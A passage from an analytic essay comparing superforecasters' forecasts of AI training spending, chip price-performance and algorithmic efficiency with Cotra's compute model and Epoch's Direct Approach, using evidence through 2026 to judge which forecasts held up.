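| Computation needed for a fixed result | Halves every 1.6 years | Halves every 2 to 3.5 years | Halves about every 9 months |

The superforecasters expected spending and compute per dollar to grow more slowly than Cotra did, but expected algorithms to improve faster. Epoch's default rates for spending growth and algorithmic progress are both higher than the superforecasters'.

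The superforecasters' answers on spending and prices together imply that the largest training run of 2050 will use about 700 times as much computation as the largest of 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 700-fold increase would take about four years.

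### Two ways to forecast spending

Team 338's members split on question 46, according to the team's rationale. The lower estimates, including the team's median, applied "a modest multiplier" to 2022 project costs. The higher estimates were based on Cotra's expectation that spending would climb quickly until it reached some outside limit, such as a company's budget or the share of GDP spent on past megaprojects.

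The low method requires only a current price and a guess at its growth. Team 337 put the current price at about $10 million and noted that AlphaZero, a game-playing program DeepMind built in 2017, and PaLM, a language model Google announced in 2022, had cost similar amounts. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, 3.5 times that price, and their median for 2030 was $100 million. If spending doubled every 8.4 years from the 2024 median, it would reach about $300 million in 2050.

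Cotra estimated how much money a company could raise by 2040 if it had already spent $1 billion on a training run in 2025 and saw a chance to build a transformative model. The largest technology companies had $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and market values about ten times as high. She thought such a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for one project, or hundreds of billions of dollars. The whole project might cost two to ten times as much as the computation for the final training run, so she allowed about $100 billion for that run. Spending would have to double slightly faster than every two and a half years to grow from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040.

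This method's weak point is its forecast of early spending. To reach $1 billion by 2025, spending had to double about every six months, and Cotra thought it "quite likely" that somebody would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and Epoch's estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, are between $43 million and $50 million. Unless someone kept a more expensive run secret, her forecast was too high from the beginning.

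Cotra guessed that the most expensive unpublished training run already cost two to eight times as much as the most expensive published one. Question 46 also counted unpublished runs, but Hadshar found no sign in the rationales that superforecasters had considered them. Multiplying their $35 million forecast by eight would give $280 million, close to Cotra's conservative figure of $300 million for 2025.

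### Why superforecasters expected spending to level off

Several teams argued that the rapid growth of the 2010s had already ended. In an influential 2018 analysis, OpenAI estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.6 months. Team 341 pointed out that on this trend the largest experiment of 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, but GPT-3 had cost less than $5 million. The team also cited a note by the research group AI Impacts, which said that continuing the trend would soon cost more than the total budget of even the biggest companies.

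Team 341 was right that a doubling every 3.6 months could not last, but the superforecasters chose a rate about 28 times slower than that. Later analysis with more data gave a doubling time of about six months. Hadshar reports an Epoch estimate that the cost of final training runs grew about threefold a year between 2009 and 2022. Applying that rate to team 337's $10 million for two years gives about $95 million.

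Team 337's claim that costs had been stuck for years depended heavily on its examples. AlphaZero was probably unusually expensive for 2017, so comparing it with PaLM hides the growth in the cost of more typical projects. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models since 2016 grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The estimate includes energy and the price of the hardware, spread over its useful life.

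Team 336 added that the "days of 'easy money' may be over", because Meta and Google were cutting costs. This was a reasonable view of the technology industry in 2022, and the same downturn had made Cotra more cautious. One member of team 340 suspected that recent spending had been partly for show and that companies would soon spend more sensibly.

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study had shown that developers were making their language models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Team 336 concluded that models above about 100 billion parameters would lack the data to train well, so companies would build smaller models and use less computation. But the cost of training depends on the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text, so a developer who follows the Chinchilla result and trains a smaller model on more text can spend as much as before. Team 336's argument works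 only if text runs out, and team 340 doubted that a shortage of text would limit developers for long, since they could turn to video and other data.

Team 340 also reported general agreement that no experiment should run for more than a few months, which might cap its cost. Epoch AI's findings give this some support. Training runs have been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, and runs of more than about nine months are probably uneconomic. Leading models would reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, so growth could slow then. However, companies can also spend more by using more chips at once, and they have done so.

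The rationales also contain arguments for much higher spending, though the median forecast reflected few of them. Team 343 expected AI to create value and so attract more money, and team 336 noted that competitors with "deep pockets" had strong incentives to develop AI. Team 337 thought it fairly likely that governments would eventually set up a project comparable to the Manhattan Project or the Large Hadron Collider. One of its members forecast astronomical spending because AI might cause explosive growth across the whole economy.

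### What the largest runs cost

The superforecasters' figure for 2024 was probably already too low when they submitted it. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, at an estimated cost above $35 million, though this was not public when the tournament closed in October.

GPT-4.5 probably had the largest known training run of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric mean of each range's endpoints gives a cost of about $390 million, eleven times the superforecasters' median forecast. Even the low end of every range gives a cost of about $130 million.

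In 2025, xAI trained Grok 4, which cost $490 million according to Epoch AI. That is about half of what Cotra expected by then and about eleven times what the superforecasters expected. It is also more than the roughly $300 million that the superforecasters' growth rate implies for 2050. Costs seem to have stayed in this range since. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data up to July 2026, and the record is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4.

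These are outside estimates, since companies rarely publish what a training run costs. They would have to be implausibly far off for the $35 million figure to be right. The evidence against Cotra's $1 billion is weaker, because a single unpublished run of that size would have made her right.

The experts did only slightly better than the superforecasters. Their median forecast for 2024 was $60 million, and Hadshar infers from their answers that they expected growth of 6% to 20% a year. The full XPT report shows that the experts began with much higher, more accurate figures and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little.

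Daniel Kokotajlo, who had reviewed Hadshar's comparison with Cotra, harshly criticized the spending forecasts in a comment. He wrote that even the most aggressive superforecasters expected record training spending of only $70 million in 2025 and $140 million in 2032, and that the conservative ones seemed to live in a world where GPT-3 had proved that scaling does not work. He then corrected the $140 million figure, which he had extrapolated from a growth rate that Hadshar had inferred. The superforecasters' actual 95th-percentile forecast for 2030 was $250 million. Kokotajlo thought his criticism was overblown but basically right, since the median forecast for 2030 was still only $100 million.

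Another commenter replied that the forecasts were low but not ridiculous, because the superforecasters had made them before ChatGPT, before Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI and before outsiders knew much about GPT-4. Kokotajlo answered that Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computation. Even the corrected $250 million is only about half of that computation budget.

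The reply excuses some of the error for 2024, when a hidden training run and a sudden boom counted against the superforecasters. It is a weaker defence of the forecasts for 2030 and 2050, because someone who knows little about the next year's news should give a wide range for the next 28 years, and a range with a 95th percentile of $250 million for 2030 is not wide. The Forecasting Research Institute's own scoring also favours extrapolating trends over applying modest multipliers. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual participants failed to beat a simple algorithm that extrapolated the current trend, and that the group medians did not clearly beat it either.

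The superforecasters may yet be right that spending cannot keep growing at past rates, though the limit would come at a far higher level than they had in mind. OpenAI quadrupled its computing capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, but it cannot keep outgrowing its suppliers, and the computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI argues that scaling can continue only if the whole build-out accelerates, which would require dramatic economic changes because capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year.

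### Whether the money went into many small experiments

Team 340 suggested that AI developers might shift to modular systems, made of separately trained parts that work together. Total spending on training could then grow considerably while each experiment stayed small. Team 339 similarly suggested that in 2050 developers might be improving long-lived models bit by bit, and that it might no longer make sense to speak of a single experiment.

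Total spending has grown much faster than spending on the largest run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, according to Epoch's reading of figures the company showed to investors. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes only 9.6% of this to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

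Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so the differences between companies mean little, but final runs were a small part of spending at all three.

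Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final run than for its predecessor's, even as the company's research computation budget rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The final run could be smaller because of new methods for post-training, the stage after pretraining on text, when developers teach a model to reason and carry out tasks. These methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's rough illustration, a model given $2 million of post-training now needed $20 million of pretraining instead of $200 million. Epoch expected the saving to be temporary, because developers would soon want to scale up the new methods too.

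A growing share of computation also goes to inference, or running finished models for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computation about evenly between research and inference in 2025, whereas research had the larger share in 2024. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure at close to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

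Team 340 was therefore right that the largest run would become a poor guide to total spending. However, the largest run did not stay small, and the gap had a different cause from the one the team gave. Companies spent the money on finding better ways to train the next model and on serving customers, rather than mainly on assembling systems from cheap, separately trained parts.

In a compute-requirement model, spending means only the cost of the largest training run, so a shift towards experiments looks like slower growth and makes the AGI date later. But companies also use experiments to discover more efficient algorithms, which the model includes as a separate input. A forecaster who lowers the spending figure because money is going into research should therefore also raise the figure for algorithmic progress. Nothing in the rationales on question 46 suggests that anyone did both.

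### The price of computation

For Question 47, participants forecast the lowest price of one GFLOPS (a billion FLOP per second) on a widely used processor. Hadshar converted the superforecasters' median for 2024 to 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, less than a fifth of what Cotra expected for 2025.

Part of that gap arises because XPT participants had to forecast a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra used the rates that large companies pay, which she put at one half to one third of the ordinary price. She also counted improvements specific to machine learning, such as faster memory access and calculations with less precise numbers, which were irrelevant to question 47.

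But a large part was simple error. Team 337 reported that five of its eight forecasters had used outdated data. Many had relied on an old version of a Wikipedia article that the question linked to, so they predicted future prices higher than those already available. The team concluded that its forecast was "also faulty for all dates and percentiles". Team 344 also complained of few forecasters, limited arguments and "erroneous inputs".

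By 2023, Epoch estimated that the best chips delivered about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, six times the superforecasters' median for 2024 and outside their 90% interval. Cotra's forecast of 3.8 × 10^18 for 2025 was also already slightly too low. Because computation was getting cheaper, her forecast was bound to be closer than theirs.

Old data can explain why the superforecasters' forecast for the 2024 price was too high, but not why they expected a slow decline afterwards, with a halving time of 4.1 years. Applying a steady trend to a starting price that is six times too high makes every later price six times too high, but leaves the halving time unchanged. The explanation for the slow decline has to come from their arguments.

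Most of the arguments for high chip prices concerned Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Teams 336 and 341 wrote that price declines had slowed since 2010, and team 341 cited an industry roadmap on the difficulty of shrinking circuits further. Team 340's strongest argument for high prices combined physical limits in manufacturing, limits on how many calculations a chip can do in parallel, and the lack of a replacement technology. Team 339 thought designers might focus on memory and let raw speed stagnate, and that scarce minerals would have other uses, such as solar cells and batteries.

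Cotra agreed that the same slowdown probably reflected diminishing returns, but gave it less weight because the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of hardware technology. She also expected a one-time sixfold gain from chips designed for deep learning, and thought that optical computing or something nobody had yet thought of might eventually bring further gains. Team 341 listed the same technologies, citing her report. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether to extrapolate from ten years of data or from fifty. Cotra called her hardware forecast the part of her report most likely to contain a mistake an expert could point out, and trusted it only up to about 2040.

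Some teams also considered war and economic decline. Teams 336 and 339 worried that a conflict in Taiwan could cut off the supply of advanced chips, and team 339 noted that the United States and China could take decades to build up their own production. A serious war would change chip prices, but it is more a reason to widen the forecast range than to move the median later. Team 337 argued similarly that catastrophes in general should affect only the 95th-percentile forecast, because its members gave them a probability of about 5%.

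Chip performance per dollar has since improved faster than either side expected. Epoch AI divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, and finds that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, but performance per dollar then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

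A comparison over nine years gives nearly the same rate as the three-year trend. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful, so it offers 37 times as much performance for the money. Performance per dollar therefore doubled about every 1.7 years. The longer comparison is useful because three years is a short period for judging a trend, and a forecaster who looked at the data in mid-2024 could have thought the superforecasters too optimistic.

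These figures use the peak speed in the chips' specifications, and real programs run slower. They also cover only AI chips, so some of the difference from the superforecasters' 4.1 years again reflects the broader wording of question 47. Team 341 gave a possible lack of demand for more efficient chips as one reason for slow progress, but quarterly spending on the AI chips in the same Epoch data rose from under $4 billion at the start of 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025.

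### Algorithmic efficiency

Question 48 was the only one of the three on which the superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra. Its baseline was AlexNet, the program that won a 2012 image-recognition contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet with 44 times less computation, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Participants forecast this factor for 2024 and 2030.

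Team 340 extrapolated the past trend. A 44-fold improvement in seven years is 72% a year, which gives a factor of about 380 in 2024 and almost 9,800 in 2030. Most members of team 336 seem to have done the same. The superforecasters' median forecast implied a mild slowdown, with a halving every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030.

Some of the arguments for a slowdown were technical. Team 340 suspected that learning to classify images requires some minimum amount of computation, and team 337 observed that a rate of improvement as high as 44-fold usually falls back towards the average. Other arguments were about whether researchers would keep working on efficiency. Team 341 noted that nobody had submitted a new result to the public table OpenAI had set up for this measure, and team 340 pointed out that researchers were now more interested in very large models than in efficient ones. Team 339 found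 stagnation and continued exponential growth about equally plausible and said that no one seemed to know which would happen.

The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra mostly because of the question they were asked. Cotra started from the same measured halving times, 13 to 16 months, but lengthened them. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow, well-defined target such as ImageNet, but can improve the training of a transformative model only indirectly, because nobody has one to practise on. Hadshar estimated that this adjustment multiplied the halving times by about 1.7. Applying the same factor to the superforecasters' answer gives a halving time of 2.7 years, in the middle of Cotra's range.

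Kokotajlo argued for an adjustment in the other direction, because a measure of the compute needed to reach an old level of performance leaves out algorithms that make entirely new abilities possible. Later evidence also suggests that ImageNet progress was faster than the 2020 study indicated. A December 2022 analysis, which Epoch used for the Direct Approach, put the halving time for image recognition at about nine months. It came out after the XPT closed, so the superforecasters could not have used it.

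### Evidence on algorithms from 2025 and 2026

Language models are now a better test of this input than image classifiers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale of ability and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computation needed for a fixed level of ability halves in less than five months, about four times as fast as the superforecasters expected for ImageNet and at least five times as fast as Cotra expected for TAI.

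These estimates depend on which models they include. If a company trains a model wastefully, a later model that matches it using ordinary methods looks like a large gain in efficiency. But such an error would have to be very large to bring the rate down to Cotra's. Her assumption that general abilities would improve more slowly than narrow ones also now looks wrong.

The newest data come from OpenAI, whose chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI companies should track pretraining loss and use it to set shared safety standards.

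In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written with Tom Cunningham for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fit two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra had forecast slower algorithmic progress than occurred.

Loss also falls when a company uses more computation or better data, so this acceleration doesn't directly measure algorithmic efficiency. The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and the model it finished around March 2026 combined all the research from that period. Once the company solved the problem, it could also use the chips it had accumulated. On this account the progress is real, but much of it happened earlier than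 it appears on the graph, and the new rate should not last. The two explanations will be easier to tell apart after another year of models.

Anthropic replied in December with its own loss data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that were the world's most capable when released. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this total includes post-training, and a reply there points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

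For comparison, training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run as of July 2026. Anthropic thus trained a more capable model a year later with at most a fifth of the computation. Kaplan also writes that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have usually been too high, so outside estimates of training costs in general call for some caution.

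At Grok 4's cost per operation, 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run of 2030. Teams 336, 337, 339 and 343 all gave better algorithms as a reason to expect low spending, arguing that they would hold down the cost of training a model. They were right about training costs for many of the best models of 2026. In a compute-requirement model, however, an algorithm that makes a capable system cheaper to train brings the date of TAI closer, even if spending does not rise.

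## What the compute models say when given the superforecasters' numbers

In a compute-requirement model, the superforecasters' forecasts of slow growth in spending and a slow fall in the price of computation make the date of TAI later, while their forecast of fast algorithmic progress makes it earlier. To find the net effect, Hadshar and FRI put the superforecasters' medians into a copy of Cotra's spreadsheet and changed nothing else. This lowered the probability that somebody can afford to train TAI by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%.

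### Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs

FRI also built two extreme versions from the 5th and 95th percentiles that participants gave for each question. The aggressive version combines the lowest plausible chip prices with the highest plausible spending and algorithmic efficiency, and the conservative version does the reverse.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 | Median year |
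|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess (2020) | 8% | 46% | – | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, aggressive | 6% | 32% | – | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 35% | 60% | 2080 or 2090 |
| Superforecasters, conservative | 1% | 7% | – | 31% | after 2100 |

Even the aggressive version gives lower probabilities than Cotra's at every date. Hadshar treats the two extreme versions as roughly a 90% confidence interval around the median, but the range between them is probably wider than that. The aggressive version requires prices, spending and algorithms all to reach their 5% extremes. If the three were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 8,000. They are surely related, so the real chance is higher, but it is probably still below 5%.

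FRI's posts give two different median years, about 2080 in Hadshar's overview of the AI forecasts and about 2090 in the more detailed comparison with Cotra. A straight line from 35% in 2070 to 60% in 2100 crosses 50% in 2088, so 2090 is probably the better figure. Using the superforecasters' inputs therefore delays the median in Cotra's 2020 model by about forty years, which is more than enough to explain the superforecasters' date of 2060 for advanced AI.

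The experts' median forecasts produce results much like the superforecasters', even though the experts' forecasts were closer to Cotra's by about an order of magnitude. Only the experts' aggressive version, at 51% by 2050, gives a higher probability than Cotra's own inputs.

### A worked example

The table shows the cost of the largest training run multiplied by FLOP per dollar, first using Cotra's 2020 inputs, which produced the 46%, and then using the superforecasters' medians.

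| | Cotra (2020) | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 2025 | 2024 |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion | $35 million |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^17 |
| FLOP in the largest run | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Cost doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar doubles every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest run in 2050 | $1 trillion | $300 million |
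| FLOP per dollar in 2050 | 4 × 10^20 | 6 × 10^19 |
| FLOP in the largest run in 2050 | 4 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^28 |

Cotra's ceiling on spending would halve her final figure, which hardly matters beside a gap of more than 20,000-fold.

Most of the gap comes from spending. Cotra's largest run in 2050 costs over 3,000 times as much as the superforecasters', while a dollar buys only about seven times as many FLOP in her forecast. The superforecasters start with more FLOP per dollar than Cotra's 2020 estimate, which she raised to 3.8 × 10^18 in 2022. Hadshar likewise found that, of the inputs FRI replaced, the doubling time of spending changed the output most.

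Cotra's total has been much more accurate so far. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, close to her 4 × 10^26 for that year, because cheaper computation made up for the smaller budget. On the superforecasters' median path, no training run uses that much compute until about 2036. With the conservative inputs, the largest run of 2050 uses about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, less than half of what xAI used for Grok 4 within three years of the tournament.

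### Why faster algorithms do not close the gap

If the computation needed for a fixed result halves every 1.6 years, it falls about 50,000-fold between 2025 and 2050. With Cotra's halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, it falls between 140-fold and 6,000-fold. The superforecasters' greater optimism about algorithms therefore gives their path a gain of between 9-fold and 360-fold relative to Cotra's, but even the higher figure leaves it dozens of times behind hers.

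In the model the benefit is smaller still, because Cotra limited how far algorithms could improve on those of 2020. She allowed a hundredfold total gain for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, a thousandfold gain for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, and more for the two most demanding anchors. FRI did not list these limits among the inputs it replaced, so they presumably stayed in place. At the superforecasters' rate, algorithms reach the hundredfold limit in eleven years and the thousandfold limit in sixteen. After that, only cheaper chips and larger budgets can bring TAI closer, and the superforecasters expected slow progress on both.

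Cotra's other limits don't affect the superforecasters' path. At their growth rate, the largest run in 2100 costs less than $20 billion, far below 1% of any plausible GDP for the largest economy, and a dollar never buys as much computation as her maximum of 10^24 FLOP. The model therefore limits the superforecasters' forecasts only where they were more optimistic than Cotra.

FRI's check suggests that the algorithmic input has little effect on the result. When Hadshar used the adjusted halving time of 2.7 years instead, the outputs barely changed. The limits would help to explain this, because even at the slower rate the requirement falls about 600-fold in 25 years, which already exceeds the limit for the short-horizon anchor.

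The 20% comes partly from the lifetime anchor, which has 5% of the weight, and otherwise from the lower tails of the other anchors. With a hundredfold gain from algorithms, the superforecasters' largest training run of 2050 is equivalent to about 2 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the median for the lifetime anchor in Epoch AI's guide but below the median for the short-horizon anchor. Even with a thousandfold gain, the run would be more than a thousand times too small to reach the median for the medium-horizon anchor, to which Cotra gave the most weight. Cotra's path passes the medians of four anchors by 2050, including the medium-horizon one.

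### The Direct Approach with the same forecasts

FRI then repeated the exercise with Epoch's Direct Approach.

| Output | Epoch's default inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | All experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year of TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| TAI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

One sentence in Hadshar's post gives the 2070 outputs as 35% and 46%, but the post's table gives 53% and 65%. The table must be right, because a model with a median of 2065 cannot give only 35% by 2070. The 35% is the output of Cotra's model, so the sentence was probably copied from the companion post.

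The superforecasters' inputs delay the median by 29 years in the Direct Approach, compared with about forty in Cotra's model. The delay is smaller partly because FRI replaced only the current cost of the largest training run, the growth in that cost, and the rate of algorithmic progress. The XPT's question about chip prices did not match any of the Direct Approach's inputs closely enough, so FRI kept Epoch's more optimistic hardware assumptions.

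The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra assumed but much more slowly than Epoch did, so their forecast moves TAI earlier in Cotra's model and later in Epoch's. Epoch assumed that efficiency improves by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, while the superforecasters' halving every 1.6 years amounts to about 0.19. All three replacements therefore push TAI later in Epoch's Direct Approach. Hadshar found that spending growth mattered most, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The starting cost had very little effect, so the superforecasters' error about GPT-4's price barely changes the result.

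The software's results also vary somewhat at random. In three of about fifty runs, the median was later than 2100, decades later than in any other run. FRI consulted Epoch, concluded that this was a glitch, and left those runs out.

### How much of the lateness the inputs explain

If the superforecasters had accepted either model and disagreed only about its inputs, they should have given TAI a 35% or 53% probability by 2070, depending on the model. In the postmortem survey, their medians were 3.75% for TAI, defined by economic growth, and 13% for AGI. Dividing these medians by the models' outputs gives a rough measure of how much of their doubt is not explained by their input forecasts.

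| Superforecasters' survey answer for 2070 | Divided by Cotra's model (35%) | Divided by the Direct Approach (53%) |
|---|---|---|
| TAI, 3.75% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| AGI, 13% | 0.37 | 0.25 |

One can read each ratio as the chance that TAI or AGI arrives by 2070 if somebody can afford the training run by then. On that reading, the median superforecaster thought an affordable training run had about a 10% chance of leading to explosive growth and a 25% to 40% chance of leading to AGI. The remaining probability covers everything a compute model leaves out or takes for granted, including the possibilities that computation isn't enough and that deployment is delayed.

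With Epoch's default inputs, the Direct Approach gives 76% by 2070, so using the superforecasters' inputs instead multiplies its output by about 0.7. FRI gives no 2070 figure for Cotra's inputs, but her 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100 suggest about 60%, in which case the superforecasters' inputs multiply her model's output by about 0.6. Both factors are closer to one than any of the four ratios in the table, so disagreement about inputs explains a real part of why the superforecasters expect AGI later, but the smaller part.

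The two steps are better compared as ratios, because the drops in percentage points depend on which step comes first. If the inputs change first, the probability falls by 25 points, from 60% to 35%, and the AGI discount then lowers it by 22 more, to 13%. The inputs look more important in that order. If a forecaster instead starts by applying the AGI ratio of 0.37 to Cotra's 60%, the probability falls by 38 points, and changing the inputs then removes only 9 more.

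These numbers are all rough. The 35% combines three separate medians, and possibly no superforecaster held all three views. The survey's 13% is also the median of a divided group. The quarter who gave AGI at least even odds by 2070 were above the probability Cotra's model produces with the group's inputs, so there may be no extra doubt to explain in their case.

The samples also differ, since 78 superforecasters answered the survey questions and only 31 or 32 forecast the inputs. This seems to matter less, because when FRI used only the inputs from superforecasters who had also taken the survey, Cotra's model still gave 35% and the Direct Approach gave 54%. The survey was unpaid, though, and some of its answers contradict one another.

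The definitions are a bigger difficulty. Epoch defines TAI as a model that performs a transformative task as well as a person. Neither that definition nor Cotra's requires world GDP to rise by 15% in a single year. Some of the gap between 53% and 3.75% comes from the difference between building such a model and seeing that growth. The AGI ratios are probably the fairer test, though full substitution for human labour is also a demanding standard.

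The forecasts about Nick Bostrom's judgement lead to a different answer. The superforecasters gave probabilities of 1% for 2030, 20.5% for 2050 and 74.8% for 2100, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives 3%, 20% and 60%. If Bostrom's judgement is a fair stand-in for TAI, the input forecasts fully explain why the superforecasters expect TAI later, and the superforecasters give a higher probability for 2100 than the model does. Hadshar notes the resemblance but considers the definitions too different to support a firm conclusion. The match could easily be a coincidence, since nothing shows that the superforecasters used the model to answer the question.

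The superforecasters' date for advanced AI is even harder to reconcile with their inputs. They gave a 50% chance by 2060, but Cotra's model, run with their own numbers, gives only 35% even by 2070. They must have thought that the four-part test needed far less computation than Cotra's TAI, or that other methods would pass it first. Their extra doubt therefore grows with the standard the AI has to meet, from none for holding a convincing conversation and playing an Atari game to a great deal for transforming the economy.

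Experts discounted the models less than superforecasters did. With the experts' inputs, the Direct Approach gives a 65% probability by 2070, while the experts' survey forecasts were 16% for TAI and 25% for AGI. Those forecasts are 0.25 and 0.38 times the model's result, compared with 0.07 and 0.25 for superforecasters. The two groups therefore disagreed about more than budgets and algorithms, and they disagreed most about whether AI would cause explosive growth.

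### The compute requirement, which the XPT did not ask about

FRI could replace only the inputs that matched an XPT question, and none of those questions covered how much computation it would take to train TAI. FRI therefore kept Cotra's training requirements distribution. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* calls this distribution the core of her model and warns against drawing strong conclusions about dates from the model alone. Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters would probably have rejected it.

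Daniel Kokotajlo thought this omission made the exercise little more than practice. He called the requirements distribution "by far the biggest cruxy input to the whole thing" and also the most subjective. When he kept Cotra's other inputs but substituted a distribution he found reasonable, the median was around 2030. He said a distribution more extreme than Cotra's could make the date as late as one liked.

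Hadshar agreed that the requirement is more subjective than the other inputs and affects the result more, but disagreed that the other inputs are unimportant. They may be negligible for somebody who shares Kokotajlo's view of the requirement, but if somebody accepts Cotra's distribution, the XPT inputs move the median from about 2050 to about 2090.

The worked example suggests that the superforecasters' inputs would delay Kokotajlo's date by less than ten years and Cotra's by about forty. On Cotra's 2020 inputs, the largest training run of 2030 would be equivalent to a little under 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so a median of 2030 implies a requirement centred near that figure. With the superforecasters' inputs, the largest run reaches that figure in the mid-2030s if algorithms can improve without limit, and in the late 2030s if their improvement is capped at a hundredfold.

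A given change in the requirement also matters more when the inputs grow slowly. Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice among Cotra's anchors made little difference compared with the growth rates. That is fair if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, because a tenfold higher requirement then delays AGI by only about one year. On the superforecasters' path, once algorithms have reached their limit, the same increase delays it by about nine years. People who expect slow growth therefore have the most reason to care about the requirement, but the XPT has no record of what its participants thought the requirement was.

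Kokotajlo's 2030 is less well documented than Cotra's 2050. When another commenter asked for a write-up of the beliefs behind it, he said there was none and pointed to a short 2021 summary and some narrower posts. In a later discussion, he recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet and adjusting every parameter, not only the requirement, until it seemed right to him. When a critic asked whether he had just looked for numbers that fitted his intuition, he said he thought working with the model had changed his intuitions. He added that it was hard to be sure, and accepted that people generally do fit models to what they already believe.

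Two later models, Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model and Epoch's GATE, set the compute requirement by Cotra's method, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Any objection to her distribution therefore applies to them too.

Another commenter pointed out that the input forecasts are not independent of beliefs about how much computation TAI needs. If the superforecasters had agreed with Kokotajlo about that requirement, they would probably have forecast higher spending, since companies spend more on a goal that looks close. A superforecaster who doubts that larger training runs lead to general intelligence has no reason to share Cotra's expectation that someone will spend $100 billion on one. Some of the delay that appears to come from the inputs may therefore come from doubt about the model, and the factors of 0.6 and 0.7 may overstate the inputs' effect.

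### Hadshar's own inputs

In a personal post that FRI did not review, Hadshar chose between the two sets of forecasts, input by input. The post disclosed Hadshar's work for FRI since November 2022 as a possible source of bias. The choices mostly favoured Cotra:

- **FLOP per dollar in 2025:** about 6 × 10^18, from extending Epoch's 2023 estimate.
- **Halving time of the price of computation:** 2.6 years, the superforecasters' aggressive figure, which is close to Cotra's.
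- **Cost of the largest run in 2025:** $650 million, halfway between Cotra's $1 billion and her conservative $300 million.
- **Doubling time of that cost:** three years, slightly longer than Cotra's.
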